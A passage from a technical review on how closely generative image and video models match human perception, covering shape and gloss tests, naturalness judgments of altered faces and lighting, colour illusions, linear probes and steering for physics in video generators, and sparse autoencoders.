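Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that an intermediate network always matches people's judgments best. For shape, this seems at odds with the steady rise in shape bias, which by itself would put the best network at or near the generative end, not around 0.5 to 0.6. The optimum may lie in the middle because they define the best network by its distance from the human reference in a plot that also includes accuracy.

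More seriously, the purely generative network never learns which label is which. Its objective depends only on p(x), which adds up the scores for all the labels. Swapping the "dog" and "clock" scores leaves that sum unchanged, so training never ties either score to dogs or clocks. Chang Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that this network's classification layer was untrained and random. They left it out of the experiment that refined the test pictures because, they said, its shape-bias scores would be unreliable. The same objection applies to every test that uses the network's own labels, so it had no real chance of coming first on the label distributions, the altered pictures or the original shape test.

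Researchers could make the comparison fairer by fitting a linear classifier to every network's internal activations but, as with other probes, the result would partly reflect what the classifier had learned. A purely generative model, trained without labels or captions, can't classify an image as a dog or a clock on its own. Text-to-image generators can do so only because they learned from captions. Label-based tests of a purely generative model can therefore show only whether its representation supports humanlike classification.

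The patch test is fairer because it compares distances between activations and needs no labels. The network with a weight of 0.6 agreed most with people's choices of the closer patch. On a second task, judging whether two patches looked the same, it scored 57.5 percent, slightly below the best ordinary classifier's 58.4 percent. The test of useful picture regions apparently doesn't need a trained label layer either, since it measures how parts of the picture affect the energy.

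Intermediate networks did best on all six tests, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems because nine of the 11 networks were intermediate. If the weight had no effect and the tests were independent, intermediate networks would still do best on all six about 30 percent of the time ((9/11)⁶). Smooth trends across neighboring weights, such as the one for shape bias, are better evidence, although most tests had only two training runs per weight.

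The evidence against purely discriminative training is stronger, because the network trained that way was compared on equal terms in all six tests and matched people best in none. The best generative weight ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, so no single mixture matched people best on every test. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that the best generative weight is lower for tasks that depend on object categories than for tasks that depend on the picture's appearance, but they proposed this only after seeing the results.

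### What the gloss results now support

The gloss test is also fair to the purely generative network. Chang Ortega and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear classifier to every network's code, as Storrs and colleagues had done, and compared its predictions with the same ratings of 50 surfaces. They first reproduced the 2021 result that the PixelVAE did better than the supervised classifier. But among their own networks, the purely discriminative one predicted the ratings better than the purely generative one. The network that weighted the two objectives equally did best, and it also did better than both 2021 models.

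This weakens the idea that the PixelVAE did best in 2021 because its objective was generative, but it doesn't refute the finding that a network can learn a humanlike representation of gloss without labels. The mixed networks were trained on labels for high and low gloss, the feature being tested, while the PixelVAE had no labels. The two generative objectives also differ. The PixelVAE's ten-number code has to help predict all the pixels, so it needs to contain information about gloss, lighting and shape. A purely generative energy-based network is trained only to distinguish plausible pictures from implausible ones, so its code may not have to separate these features as much.

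A GAN can also learn to represent gloss without labels. In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) trained StyleGAN2 on 10,080 pictures of objects in charcoal, ink and oil-paint styles, with seven levels of gloss. An encoder represented each picture as 16 lists of 512 numbers, one list for each layer of the generator. Information about gloss was concentrated in layer 6, while layer 8 mainly held the painting style and later layers held color. A linear model fitted to layer 6 ranked held-out pictures by gloss almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97).

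That correlation is with the gloss setting used in rendering, not with people's ratings. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues tested people on pictures from a different generator, Stable Diffusion XL, which they had adapted to use the GAN's codes for gloss and style. Twenty-one participants sorted sets of five pictures from matte to glossy and put 79 percent of them in exactly the intended position, compared with 66 percent for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. So people can see the changes in gloss that the codes produce, but the study didn't test whether the GAN shares people's errors, such as seeing bumpier surfaces as glossier.

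The training pictures mattered too. In an existing collection, artists had painted a separate model sphere for each level of gloss, so the brushstrokes changed with the gloss. A preliminary network trained on that collection showed signs of grouping pictures by brushstroke instead of gloss. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues then made new pictures with the same stroke pattern at every level of gloss, and used them to train the network in which layer 6 captured gloss.

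## Altered faces and impossible lighting: do generators find the same images unnatural?

The PixelVAE's gloss predictions followed people's ratings even where people misjudged the material. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, looked for a similar match in 25 open generators, 16 for images and nine for video. Fukiage altered pictures in ways people sometimes miss, asked people to rate how natural the pictures looked, and compared the ratings with the error each generator makes when it removes noise from the same pictures. Generators are trained directly to reduce this kind of error, so the comparison needs no probe and no fitting to human answers.

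### The altered pictures

The faces use the Thatcher illusion, which Thompson first described in 1980 and named after Margaret Thatcher. A photographed face looks grotesque when its eyes and mouth are turned upside down and the rest is left alone. When the whole altered picture is turned upside down, most people barely notice anything wrong. A prominent explanation is that people are less sensitive to the spatial relations between facial features when a face is inverted, but *Is the Thatcher Illusion Modulated by Face Familiarity?* calls this explanation controversial. Fukiage flipped the eyes and mouth in 140 photographs and used each face both upright and inverted, which gave 280 pairs of original and altered pictures.

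Another 288 pairs showed computer-rendered scenes, 96 for each of three changes in lighting:

- **Shadows.** Two objects hover just above a floor. Mirroring the floor from left to right, but not the objects, gives each object the other's shadow.
- **Reflections.** The same operation on a reflective floor gives each object the other's reflection.
- **Light direction.** Three objects stand under one light. Mirroring only the middle one makes its shading disagree with that of its neighbors.

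These changes rearrange parts of the picture without adding or removing any objects. Across seven experiments, *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* found that people have only a limited ability to tell consistent scenes from inconsistent ones. A model whose error rose at every violation of physics would therefore not match human perception.

Observers saw one picture at a time and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Fukiage kept the ratings of 143 people for the faces and 105 for the lighting, after excluding those whose answers correlated too weakly with everyone else's. This criterion removed 36 of the 52 people who had judged light direction, but including them hardly changed the typical correlation between models and people (0.26 instead of 0.28). A more important limitation is that the instructions told observers what to look for, such as whether a shadow's shape fitted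 its object, so the ratings don't measure first impressions.

### Prediction error as a measure of naturalness

For each picture x, the program adds noise, has the model make its usual prediction, and computes

L(x) = average squared prediction error over all noise levels and noise patterns.

Fukiage used 100 noise levels for image models and 50 for video models, with 20 noise patterns at each level. Video models received the still picture repeated as a short clip. With suitable weights for the noise levels, this kind of error is related to the probability the model assigns to a picture. Fukiage weighted all levels equally, so L is only a proxy for that probability.

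Raw error is a poor measure of naturalness because it depends heavily on how much detail a picture contains. Suppose a model produces these invented errors for a busy street and a plain portrait:

| Picture | Error, original | Error, altered | Change in error | Drop in people's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street with two shadows swapped | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Face with eyes and mouth flipped | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.020 | 2.5 |

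The untouched street is much less natural than the distorted face by raw error (0.300 versus 0.120), because leaves, windows and paving are harder to predict than smooth skin. Subtracting the original's error from the altered version's removes most of the error the two versions share. The remaining changes, 0.001 and 0.020, put the alterations in the same order as people do. Fukiage also used the same noise patterns for both versions, so chance differences in the noise don't affect the result.

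The real data show the same problem. The median correlation between the altered pictures' raw error and people's ratings of unnaturalness was −0.09 for faces and −0.20 for lighting. A good measure would give a clearly positive correlation. But the changes in error correlated positively with the drops in rating for all 25 models on both tasks.

### How closely the models matched people

The table gives correlations across individual pairs. Fukiage scored each vision encoder by the distance between its representations of the original and altered pictures. The image-quality metrics include PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

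| Score | Faces | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Best generator | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Five best generators, median | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| All 25 generators, median | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Five best of 12 encoders, median | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Five quality metrics that use the original, median | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Five quality metrics that use one picture at a time, median | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The high correlations for faces depend partly on the Thatcher illusion itself, because a model can get one just by reproducing the gap between responses to upright and inverted faces. Fukiage put the responses on one scale by dividing each average change by the standard deviation of the changes across the task. People scored 2.73 for upright faces and 1.09 for inverted ones, and the median generator scored 2.24 and 0.84. After Fukiage subtracted the average for each orientation, the median correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.41 and the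 best from 0.84 to 0.53. For lighting, a similar correction lowered the correlation of the best model, a version of the video generator Wan2.1, only from 0.64 to 0.62.

Some impossible lighting that people tolerate also had little effect on the models. When two teapots facing different ways swapped shadows, people found the result clearly unnatural (1.46 on the same scale), but they noticed almost nothing when two copies of a complicated knot swapped shadows. The best generators' errors followed this pattern closely. The best encoders' responses did not reflect such differences. They responded almost equally to the teapots (0.28) and to a pair of model cows (0.27) whose swapped shadows people hardly noticed.

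Maps of the error show that it increased mostly around the eyes and mouth in upright faces. In the lighting scenes, it also increased in parts that Fukiage hadn't altered, such as the objects directly above the swapped shadows. The models' predictions for an object therefore depend partly on whether its surroundings fit it.

Agreement with people on lighting appears mostly in newer or larger models. The earlier *A comparison of image naturalness perception between humans and image generative models* (Fukiage, 2025) tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, and found correlations between 0.22 and 0.26 for lighting. Their scores were almost the same in the larger study. The 25 models in that study also differ in architecture, training data and later tuning, so it can't show how much of the agreement comes from the generative objective. Training on captions or on people's preferences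 doesn't seem to be necessary, since a model trained only on ImageNet reached a correlation of 0.58 for faces.

### What the comparison with encoders can show

Generators and encoders might match people for the same reason. Fukiage tested this with partial correlations, which measure what one score still explains after accounting for another. If h is the human judgment, G the generator's score and X the encoder's, then

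r(h, G | X) = (r_hG − r_hX × r_GX) / √((1 − r_hX²)(1 − r_GX²)).

Suppose the generator correlates with people at 0.8, the encoder at 0.6, and the two with each other at 0.6. The generator's partial correlation with people is then 0.44 / 0.64, or about 0.69, and the encoder's is 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25. In this example, the encoder adds little to the generator's score in predicting people's judgments.

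The actual medians for faces were 0.68 for generators and 0.13 for encoders. For lighting they were 0.51 and 0.38, so each kind of score contained information missing from the other. On reflections alone, the encoders did better (0.58 against 0.35).

This comparison is limited because an encoder's distance from a normal face to a distorted one is the same as the distance back. The distance therefore measures how much the picture changed, not whether it became less natural, whereas a generator's error can rise or fall. Fukiage partly compensated by using the layer of each encoder that best matched people. But a probe fitted to people's ratings might find information about naturalness that an encoder's distances don't capture. The result shows that a generator's error is a better ready-made measure for these pictures, but it doesn't show that encoders represent less about what looks natural.

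### Agreement comes before sensitivity

Averaging over noise levels hides how the results change during denoising. At each level, Fukiage measured sensitivity, which is the average rise in error for altered pictures, and agreement, which is how well the rises for individual pairs correlate with people's ratings. On a schedule running from 0 (almost all noise) to 1 (almost clean), sensitivity peaked later than agreement in 20 of the 25 models for faces and in all 25 for lighting. The median gap was 0.14 for faces and 0.44 for lighting, but only 0.05 for shadows alone.

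Fukiage's explanation is based on the order in which models generate images, from coarse structure to fine detail. At intermediate noise levels, a model's prediction depends on the scene's layout and whether its parts fit together, which is also what the observers were judging. At low noise, the prediction is mainly about fine detail. An alteration can still raise the error there, but the increase is less closely related to how wrong the picture looks to a person. A model can therefore become more sensitive to an alteration while matching people's judgments less well.

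### Reflection color, blur and missing shadows

People and generators disagreed most clearly about the color of reflections. In these scenes, two objects of the same shape but different colors exchanged reflections. People already found the cubes' reflections very unnatural (1.73) when the colors were a twentieth of the color circle apart, and the score rose only to 2.25 when the colors were opposite. The median for the best generators rose from 0.48 to 2.48 over the same range. People treated almost any mismatch as an error, while the generators' scores grew with the size of the color difference. The instructions may explain part of this, because they told observers to give the top rating only if the reflection matched the object.

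The models also diverged from people when objects of different shapes exchanged reflections. People found all these swaps about equally unnatural, with scores from 1.78 to 2.16, while the generators' scores ranged from 0.76 for a cube and a sphere to 2.79 for a teapot and a cow. Larger models showed a greater rise in error for altered reflections, but their agreement with people was no better. Disagreement between observers can't explain the mismatch, since the noise ceiling was 0.93. The models therefore respond to altered reflections but weigh them differently from people.

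Two further tests show how much the method depends on the choice of alterations. In the first, Fukiage measured the error of five pixel-based generators on CSIQ, a benchmark of photographs with common kinds of damage. With added noise, the error rose as people's quality ratings fell, but with blur, JPEG compression or reduced contrast, worse-looking pictures tended to have lower errors. A blurred picture is easier for the model to predict because it contains less fine detail.

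The second test removed one object's shadow instead of swapping two. The error fell in every model tested, even though an object without a shadow is physically wrong in these scenes. Subtracting the original's error can't correct for this, because removing the shadow simplifies the picture. In the invented example, deleting a shadow from the street might lower the error from 0.300 to 0.290, so the altered street would count as more natural than the real one.

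These failures follow from the objective, because changes in fine detail, even invisible ones, can easily affect a generator's error more than a missing shadow does. The correlations of 0.84 and 0.64 therefore apply to alterations that keep the amount of detail nearly constant, and the error isn't a general test of whether a picture looks natural.

### Color and brightness illusions

The Thatcher illusion hides a real alteration. In a brightness illusion, people see a difference that isn't there: a gray square on a white background looks darker than an identical square on black. Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, tested whether diffusion models show similar shifts. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 in reverse, as follows:

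1. Encode the illusion with the image compressor.
2. Have the denoising network estimate the noise in the code, even though nobody has added any.
3. Move the code a small step toward more noise, using that estimate in place of random noise, and repeat.
4. After five or ten steps, decode the result and measure the patches that were identical at the start.

In the gray-square example, the square on white gradually became darker than the one on black, which matches what people see. The researchers then applied the procedure to collections of known illusions and counted how often the shift went in the expected direction. After ten steps, it did for 90 to 100 percent of the pictures in three collections of color illusions.

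On a collection of 22,366 brightness illusions, the model scored 100 percent with diffusion steps, but its image compressor alone scored 73 percent. When the marked region had to become darker to count as a success, the scores fell to 84 percent and zero. The test measures only the marked region, so darkening the whole picture would also count as success.

For these existing illusions, the researchers compared the model's shift with the direction of the human effect recorded in the collections, but not with its strength. They tested people only on new illusions, which they made by steering another generator, DeepFloyd, until identical patches diverged in its intermediate images. Fifteen observers judged the patches to be different in 64 percent of 40 such pictures, compared with 13 percent of 40 control pictures. The procedure can therefore produce illusions that work on people. But success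 doesn't require a model that represents color as people do, because placing one patch on a light background and the other on a dark one would also fool many viewers.

The shifts may also have a simpler cause. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) suggest that noise destroys a patch's surroundings faster than the patch itself, depending on how fine the patterns are. They didn't test this interpretation separately.

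### Shared features or shared image statistics?

A shared error is usually better evidence of similarity than a shared correct answer. A light meter's readings match people's judgments of brightness when those judgments are correct, but they don't reproduce people's mistakes. Still, two systems can make the same mistake because they learned from similar images, even if they represent those images differently.

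*Color Visual Illusions* (2020) explains many illusions by how likely small patches of color are in natural scenes. On this account, people misjudge a patch because they interpret it as what such patches usually are. Any system that fits the same statistics could then err in the same direction.

Results from very simple networks support this explanation. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained small networks to remove noise and blur from photographs, then tested them on classic illusions. The outputs shifted in the same direction as human perception in about 80 percent of cases. One fixed linear filter could reproduce about 95 percent of these networks' responses, so even a very simple model can evidently match the direction of an illusion.

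The same study also compared the networks with people quantitatively, using a color-matching task in which the observer adjusts a patch on a neutral background until it looks the same as a patch on a colored background. The small networks' matches shifted toward the surrounding color, the opposite of people's. A much deeper denoising network showed almost no illusion. So networks that agree with people on the direction of most illusions can still disagree with them when researchers measure the effect more carefully.

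The Thatcher illusion also depends on what a network has seen. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, measured it as

(d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted),

where each d is the distance between a network's representations of a normal face and its altered version. A positive value means that the alteration matters more in upright faces. The value was high in a network trained to recognize faces. In a network with a similar architecture trained on objects, it was positive in some middle layers but slightly negative at the end, and an untrained network showed no effect. People and photograph collections both encounter faces mostly upright, which could be enough to produce the illusion in both.

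*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) found that two vision-language models gave the same answer as people for many illusions. For some figures, though, they gave that answer even for control versions that don't fool people. They may share the error in these cases because they have learned how people describe the figures.

Fukiage's results are stronger evidence than a match in direction, because the best models also ranked many individual alterations roughly as people did, which shared statistics alone wouldn't guarantee. In photographs, a reflection nearly always has the color of its object, so every model could have learned this, but small mismatches affected the models' errors much less than they affected people's judgments. A squared-error objective may be part of the reason, since a small color difference adds little to the error however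 implausible it is. But L is a single number computed from a model's predictions, so models with quite different internal features could produce similar values.

To show that a model and people share a feature, researchers have to look inside the model. Ranka and Chopra tried this with six denoising models and three classifiers, using 35 color illusions that each contain two identical regions. Every denoising model had at least one layer whose responses to the two regions showed at least a medium-sized difference, while the classifiers showed smaller differences. In one denoising model, switching off the 140 most illusion-sensitive channels in a layer reduced the difference in a later layer by 44 percent, compared with about 5 percent when random channels were switched off.

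Yet when Ranka and Chopra inserted activations from an illusion into the generation of a matching control picture, this affected later layers but didn't measurably change the pixels in any of the four models tested. The link to human vision is also uncertain, because they compared the activations with a computer model of brightness perception, not with people's judgments, and one untrained network showed as large a difference (0.74) as its trained version (0.71).

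## Motion and physical plausibility inside video generators

Video generators can encode information about motion that their videos don't reflect. Probes on their activations can recover an object's speed, the strength of gravity, and whether an event is physically possible. Yet the videos often break basic physical rules, such as when one solid object passes through another.

### What the videos get wrong

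Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark of filmed experiments covering 66 scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Each scenario was filmed twice from three angles. A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the final frame of that clip, usually with a text description, and must produce the next five seconds.

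The scoring program marks the pixels that change and compares these motion maps with those of the real video. If the real and the generated motion each cover 100 pixels and share 60, the overlap is 60 / 140, or 0.43. Three versions of this measure check where things move, where and when, and where and how much. In outline, the score is 100 times

average of (overlap with the real video / overlap between two real takes) − extra pixel error.

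According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), a score of 100 would mean that a model's videos were indistinguishable from a real second take in their motion maps. Of the eight models tested in 2025, VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0. Yet Sora's videos were the most realistic by another test, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick out the generated video from each pair. It identified Sora's only 55.6 percent of the time. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and score, although eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated. Sora also lost points for cutting to a different shot, although this is not a physical error.

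Scores have risen a lot since then. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that its largest model scores 43.8 when given one starting frame and 59.7 when given the three seconds of video.

Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos, and motion unrelated to the experiment in 59. Given the original description of a rubber duck sitting on a table, the generator Wan 2.2 added a hand that touched the duck. Correcting the benchmark changed the order of six newer models, with Wan 2.2 falling from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because clearer prompts reduced unwanted camera movement.

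Even the corrected score measures, in the words of *SPAR* (2026), "continuation similarity to the reference video". This can favor the wrong model when an experiment has more than one possible outcome. Suppose a ball rolls off a ridge to the left (−1) or to the right (+1) equally often. A generator that reproduces these odds exactly has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so 2 on average. A generator that always leaves the ball in the middle has a squared error of only 1, although it is wrong every time. A related puzzle is that using fewer denoising steps can raise physics scores. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) tests in five open models whether the videos become more realistic or the score rewards a change in how much they vary.

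Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided these problems by training their own generators on simulated videos of simple shapes moving and colliding, so the correct continuation was always known. The generators did well on motion like that in the training videos but failed outside its range, and scaling up alone didn't fix this. They behaved as if they were copying the closest training example, judged mostly by color, then by size, velocity and shape. So a generator that has seen only red balls and blue squares might treat a blue ball like a blue square. This ranking is poorly suited to predicting motion, which depends on an object's velocity but not its color.

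### Reading possible and impossible events

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal representations of three open video generators, WAN, CogVideoX and LTX. Its two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel, pair possible events with impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The labels came with the benchmarks, so the study tests whether impossible events can be decoded from the representations, not whether the representations match viewers' judgments of what looks odd.

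To get activations for existing videos, the researchers ran generation backward, as Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues had done with illusions. This turned each video's compressed code into noise in 100 small steps. Halfway through, the researchers recorded the activations of every block of layers, averaged them over all positions in the video, and fitted a linear probe for each block.

The probes on WAN classified 81.27 percent of videos correctly, averaged over blocks and both benchmarks. Guessing would give 50 percent. The same average was 71.36 percent for V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained to predict missing parts of a video in its own representation. All three generators in the study beat all four encoders. But Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, cite another comparison from the same year in which V-JEPA did best, so the ranking is unsettled.

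The advantage also disappeared on IntPhys 2, which has photorealistic scenes and moving cameras. Every model, generator or encoder, scored between roughly 55 and 68 percent on it. In a separate test on simulated flying balls, linear probes recovered the starting position almost perfectly from all three generators. They recovered the starting velocity slightly less well, with an R² of 0.88 for WAN and at least 0.99 for the other two. WAN was the best of the three at separating possible from impossible events but the worst on velocity, so neither score measures general knowledge of physics.

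### Why a probe at chance doesn't show that information is missing

Esmati and colleagues also fitted probes to the compressed video codes, before the denoising network had processed them. These probes scored 50 percent, and the researchers concluded that the network constructs the physical signal itself. But in their procedure, the network computes every later state from the code and the prompt, and the prompt doesn't indicate which videos are impossible. The codes must therefore already have contained the information, and the network could only have made it easier to read.

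A small example shows how a linear probe can miss information that is plainly there. Suppose a ball may or may not be visible before a screen goes up and after it comes down, and the code has one number for each moment:

| Before | After | Event | Possible? | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the ball stays | yes | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | there is no ball | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | the ball vanishes | no | 1 |
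| 0 | 1 | a ball appears | no | 1 |

A linear probe computes a × before + b × after. It gives the two possible videos scores of a + b and 0, and the two impossible ones scores of a and b. Both pairs have the same average whatever the weights are. Counting ties as half, the probe ranks a possible video above an impossible one exactly half the time. The absolute difference between before and after separates the possible videos from the impossible ones perfectly.

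Ghorbani found much the same in real codes, made by compressing the 360 IntPhys development videos with Wan 2.1's compressor. Each readout's score was how often it rated a possible video above an impossible version of the same scene. Every linear readout of the codes scored between 50 and 55 percent, even those that kept the order of frames and a coarse spatial grid. A linear probe fitted to the absolute size of the change from frame to frame in each grid cell scored 77.9 percent, and adding the original grid values raised this to 79.6 percent. With shuffled labels, 95 percent of scores were below 56.7 percent.

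Still, the denoising network probably makes the information much easier to use. Ghorbani's best readout got only 62.1 percent right when it had to judge each video alone, as the probes of Esmati and colleagues did. The figure for WAN was 81.27 percent, but it also covers a second benchmark, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

Esmati and colleagues also ran WAN backward in 20 steps instead of 100. WAN could still rebuild the video from the resulting noise with only mild loss, but probe accuracy fell from 82 to 57 percent. They take this as evidence that the information about physics lies in the exact path from noise to video. However, noise that can be used to rebuild the video must still contain most of what distinguishes a possible event from an impossible one, so the larger steps evidently made that information harder for a linear probe to read.

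### Speed and gravity at the object's location

Kneifl and colleagues probed for quantities with exact values instead of a yes-or-no label. They rendered 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls, and a ball flying through the air under varying gravity. They compressed each video, added noise, ran the network once with an empty prompt, and averaged the activations in a small disk around the ball. The table gives the R² of linear probes when signal and noise were equally strong, with the score of the same kind of probe on the network's input in parentheses:

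| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Gravity, averaged over the whole picture | 0.13 (0.06) | 0.23 (−0.07) | 0.17 (0.01) |
| Angle between two balls' paths before they collide | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |

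The disk covers only 1 to 2 percent of the positions, yet it gives a far better estimate of gravity than the whole picture does. A disk of the same size that follows the ball's mirror image does clearly worse. Gravity can be inferred only from how the ball's position changes over time, so the network must combine information from several frames and make the result readable at the ball's position.

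The low scores in parentheses don't mean that the input lacks this information, for the reason just given. The averaging probably puts the input at a particular disadvantage, because gravity has to be inferred from the ball's position, and a small disk cut out around the ball looks much the same wherever the ball is.

In Wan and CogVideoX, probes could recover the rolling ball's speed and direction even when the noise had 10,000 times the power of the signal. Wan encodes each of these videos as about two million numbers, so a signal too faint to detect in any one number can still be detected across all of them. The network extracts that signal, but a linear probe on the input can't.

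Kneifl and colleagues tested whether the probes had merely learned the look of the scenes by applying them to videos with a different floor, a can in place of the ball, a side view, or five colliding balls instead of two. Without adjustment, the probes often failed badly, mostly because their readings were off by a constant factor or offset. After they corrected only those two numbers, using ten videos of the new scene, the median R² was 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, compared with about 0.98 on the original scenes. For Open-Sora, it was only 0.295.

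### Making a ball roll the other way

Kneifl and colleagues also tested whether the generators use what the probes read. They fitted a probe for left against right that had separate weights for every position and frame, and used those weights as a direction in which to push the activations. They then chose 52 starting noises from which each model had produced a ball rolling left. During the first ten of 40 denoising steps, they pushed the activations of one block about a quarter of the way toward "right":

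| Result | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed toward right, rolled right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt asked for right, rolled right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Pushed the opposite way, rolled right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pushed the opposite way, still rolled left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The push changed the direction more often than the prompt did, and the opposite push never sent a ball to the right, so the generators use this information. But the edits were imprecise, as the last row shows. The opposite push should have left the balls rolling left, and in Open-Sora two thirds of them no longer had a clear leftward path. The edit may also work without changing any representation of velocity. The probe has separate weights for each position and frame, so its direction can act as a map of where a ball rolling right would be at each moment, much as Chen and colleagues'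 edits controlled where Stable Diffusion put an object.

Kneifl and colleagues couldn't steer the other quantities. A probe with separate weights for every position needs more than 200 videos to train, and pushing every position in the same direction spoiled the video before it changed the motion.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Part of the gap may come from comparing two different tasks. In both video studies, the network received a complete video, so the outcome was already in its input. In Physics-IQ, a generator must predict the outcome from three seconds of video or a single frame. Neither video study measured how often the same models break physical rules when they generate the same scenes.

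Ghorbani did measure both in the same samples, in models that generate human movement as joint positions. The activations added little to the model's own estimate of the finished movement, except early in denoising, when they helped predict how fast a jumping body would fall. That advantage had shrunk to less than 0.02 in R² by the time denoising was 60 percent complete. The most common error, bodies hovering just above the floor, was also visible in the estimate. When the estimate showed hovering a fifth of the way through denoising, the body hovered in the finished movement about 80 percent of the time. These models are much simpler than video generators. The probes also predicted what the finished movement would do, whether or not it was physically plausible, and a model can represent that a body will hover without representing that hovering is impossible.

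Some of the errors in videos come from chance in sampling. For the version of Cosmos that starts from one frame, the Physics-IQ score rose from 43.8 to 48.9 when a separate scoring model picked the best of several videos. A better way of picking might raise the score further. The number of denoising steps could also matter, since probes did much worse with 20 steps, but Esmati and colleagues didn't test whether more steps improve the physics in the videos.

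Guidance could also explain why generators produce implausible motion. Most generators run the network both with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference, which makes the video follow the text more closely. Esmati and colleagues recorded activations without this exaggeration, and Kneifl and colleagues used an empty prompt, so strong guidance could override a motion that the network represents correctly. These studies did not vary the guidance to test this. The prompt can also make motion look plausible when the network represents it poorly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, point out that a generated apple may fall because of the scene or because the text said so.

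The steering experiment rules out the possibility that the generators hold information about a rolling ball's direction but ignore it. It doesn't rule this out for gravity or speed. Esmati and colleagues tried a broader intervention, adding noise to one block at a time and using their probes to measure how much less plausible the resulting video was. In WAN the most sensitive blocks were around the third to fifth, while plausibility was easiest to read at block 22 of 30. But noise in an early block can damage a video in many ways, and the probes used to measure the damage were themselves under investigation. The result shows that the block where plausibility is easiest to read needn't be the most influential, but it doesn't show where the network uses physics.

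The probes might also rely on cues specific to the benchmark. Tests on new scenes largely rule this out for speed and direction in Wan and CogVideoX, but nobody ran such tests for plausibility. Ghorbani's readout did well on IntPhys by measuring how abruptly small regions change, which is a sensible way to detect a vanishing object but requires no knowledge of gravity or collisions. The generators' activations may contain a better version of the same cue, and the low scores on IntPhys 2 are consistent with this.

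Finally, a model can represent the state of a scene accurately and still continue it wrongly. Kneifl and colleagues note that their probes read quantities such as speed but don't test whether the model relates those quantities by the right law. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behavior but don't enforce the laws themselves. The generators that Kang and colleagues trained fit this description. A model that continues a video by copying the closest training example needs to represent velocity well enough to find that example, but it doesn't need a rule for velocities it has never seen.

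## Which concepts appear too rarely or too often in generated images

The studies described so far tested features that researchers had picked beforehand, such as depth, gloss or speed. A generator may also have gaps that nobody thought to check. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) searched for such gaps by comparing photographs with generated images on 32,000 features. They used a program called a sparse autoencoder to extract the features from the activations of a vision network, rather than choosing them by hand.

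### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites another network's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a list of numbers, as long as the activation vector it helps to rebuild. For an activation vector x, the program works in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x for every entry. The result is that entry's activation, z.
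2. A sparsity rule sets most of these activations to zero and leaves none negative. The rule called TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest.
3. The decoder multiplies each entry d by its activation and adds up the results, giving the copy x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b, where b is a fixed offset.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and designs that use TopK can do without it.

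Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary entries are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild x together, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but the third can rebuild it alone with an activation of 5. If only one entry may be active, the third is the best choice. A direction that recurs in many pictures of rings is therefore likely to get its own entry.

The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers, because networks appear to represent more features than they have numbers. A single number therefore often responds to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cellphones and rulers.

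*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. Unlike an ordinary probe, it needs only activations, not labeled pictures. People work out afterwards what each entry responds to, and the resulting list may be incomplete.

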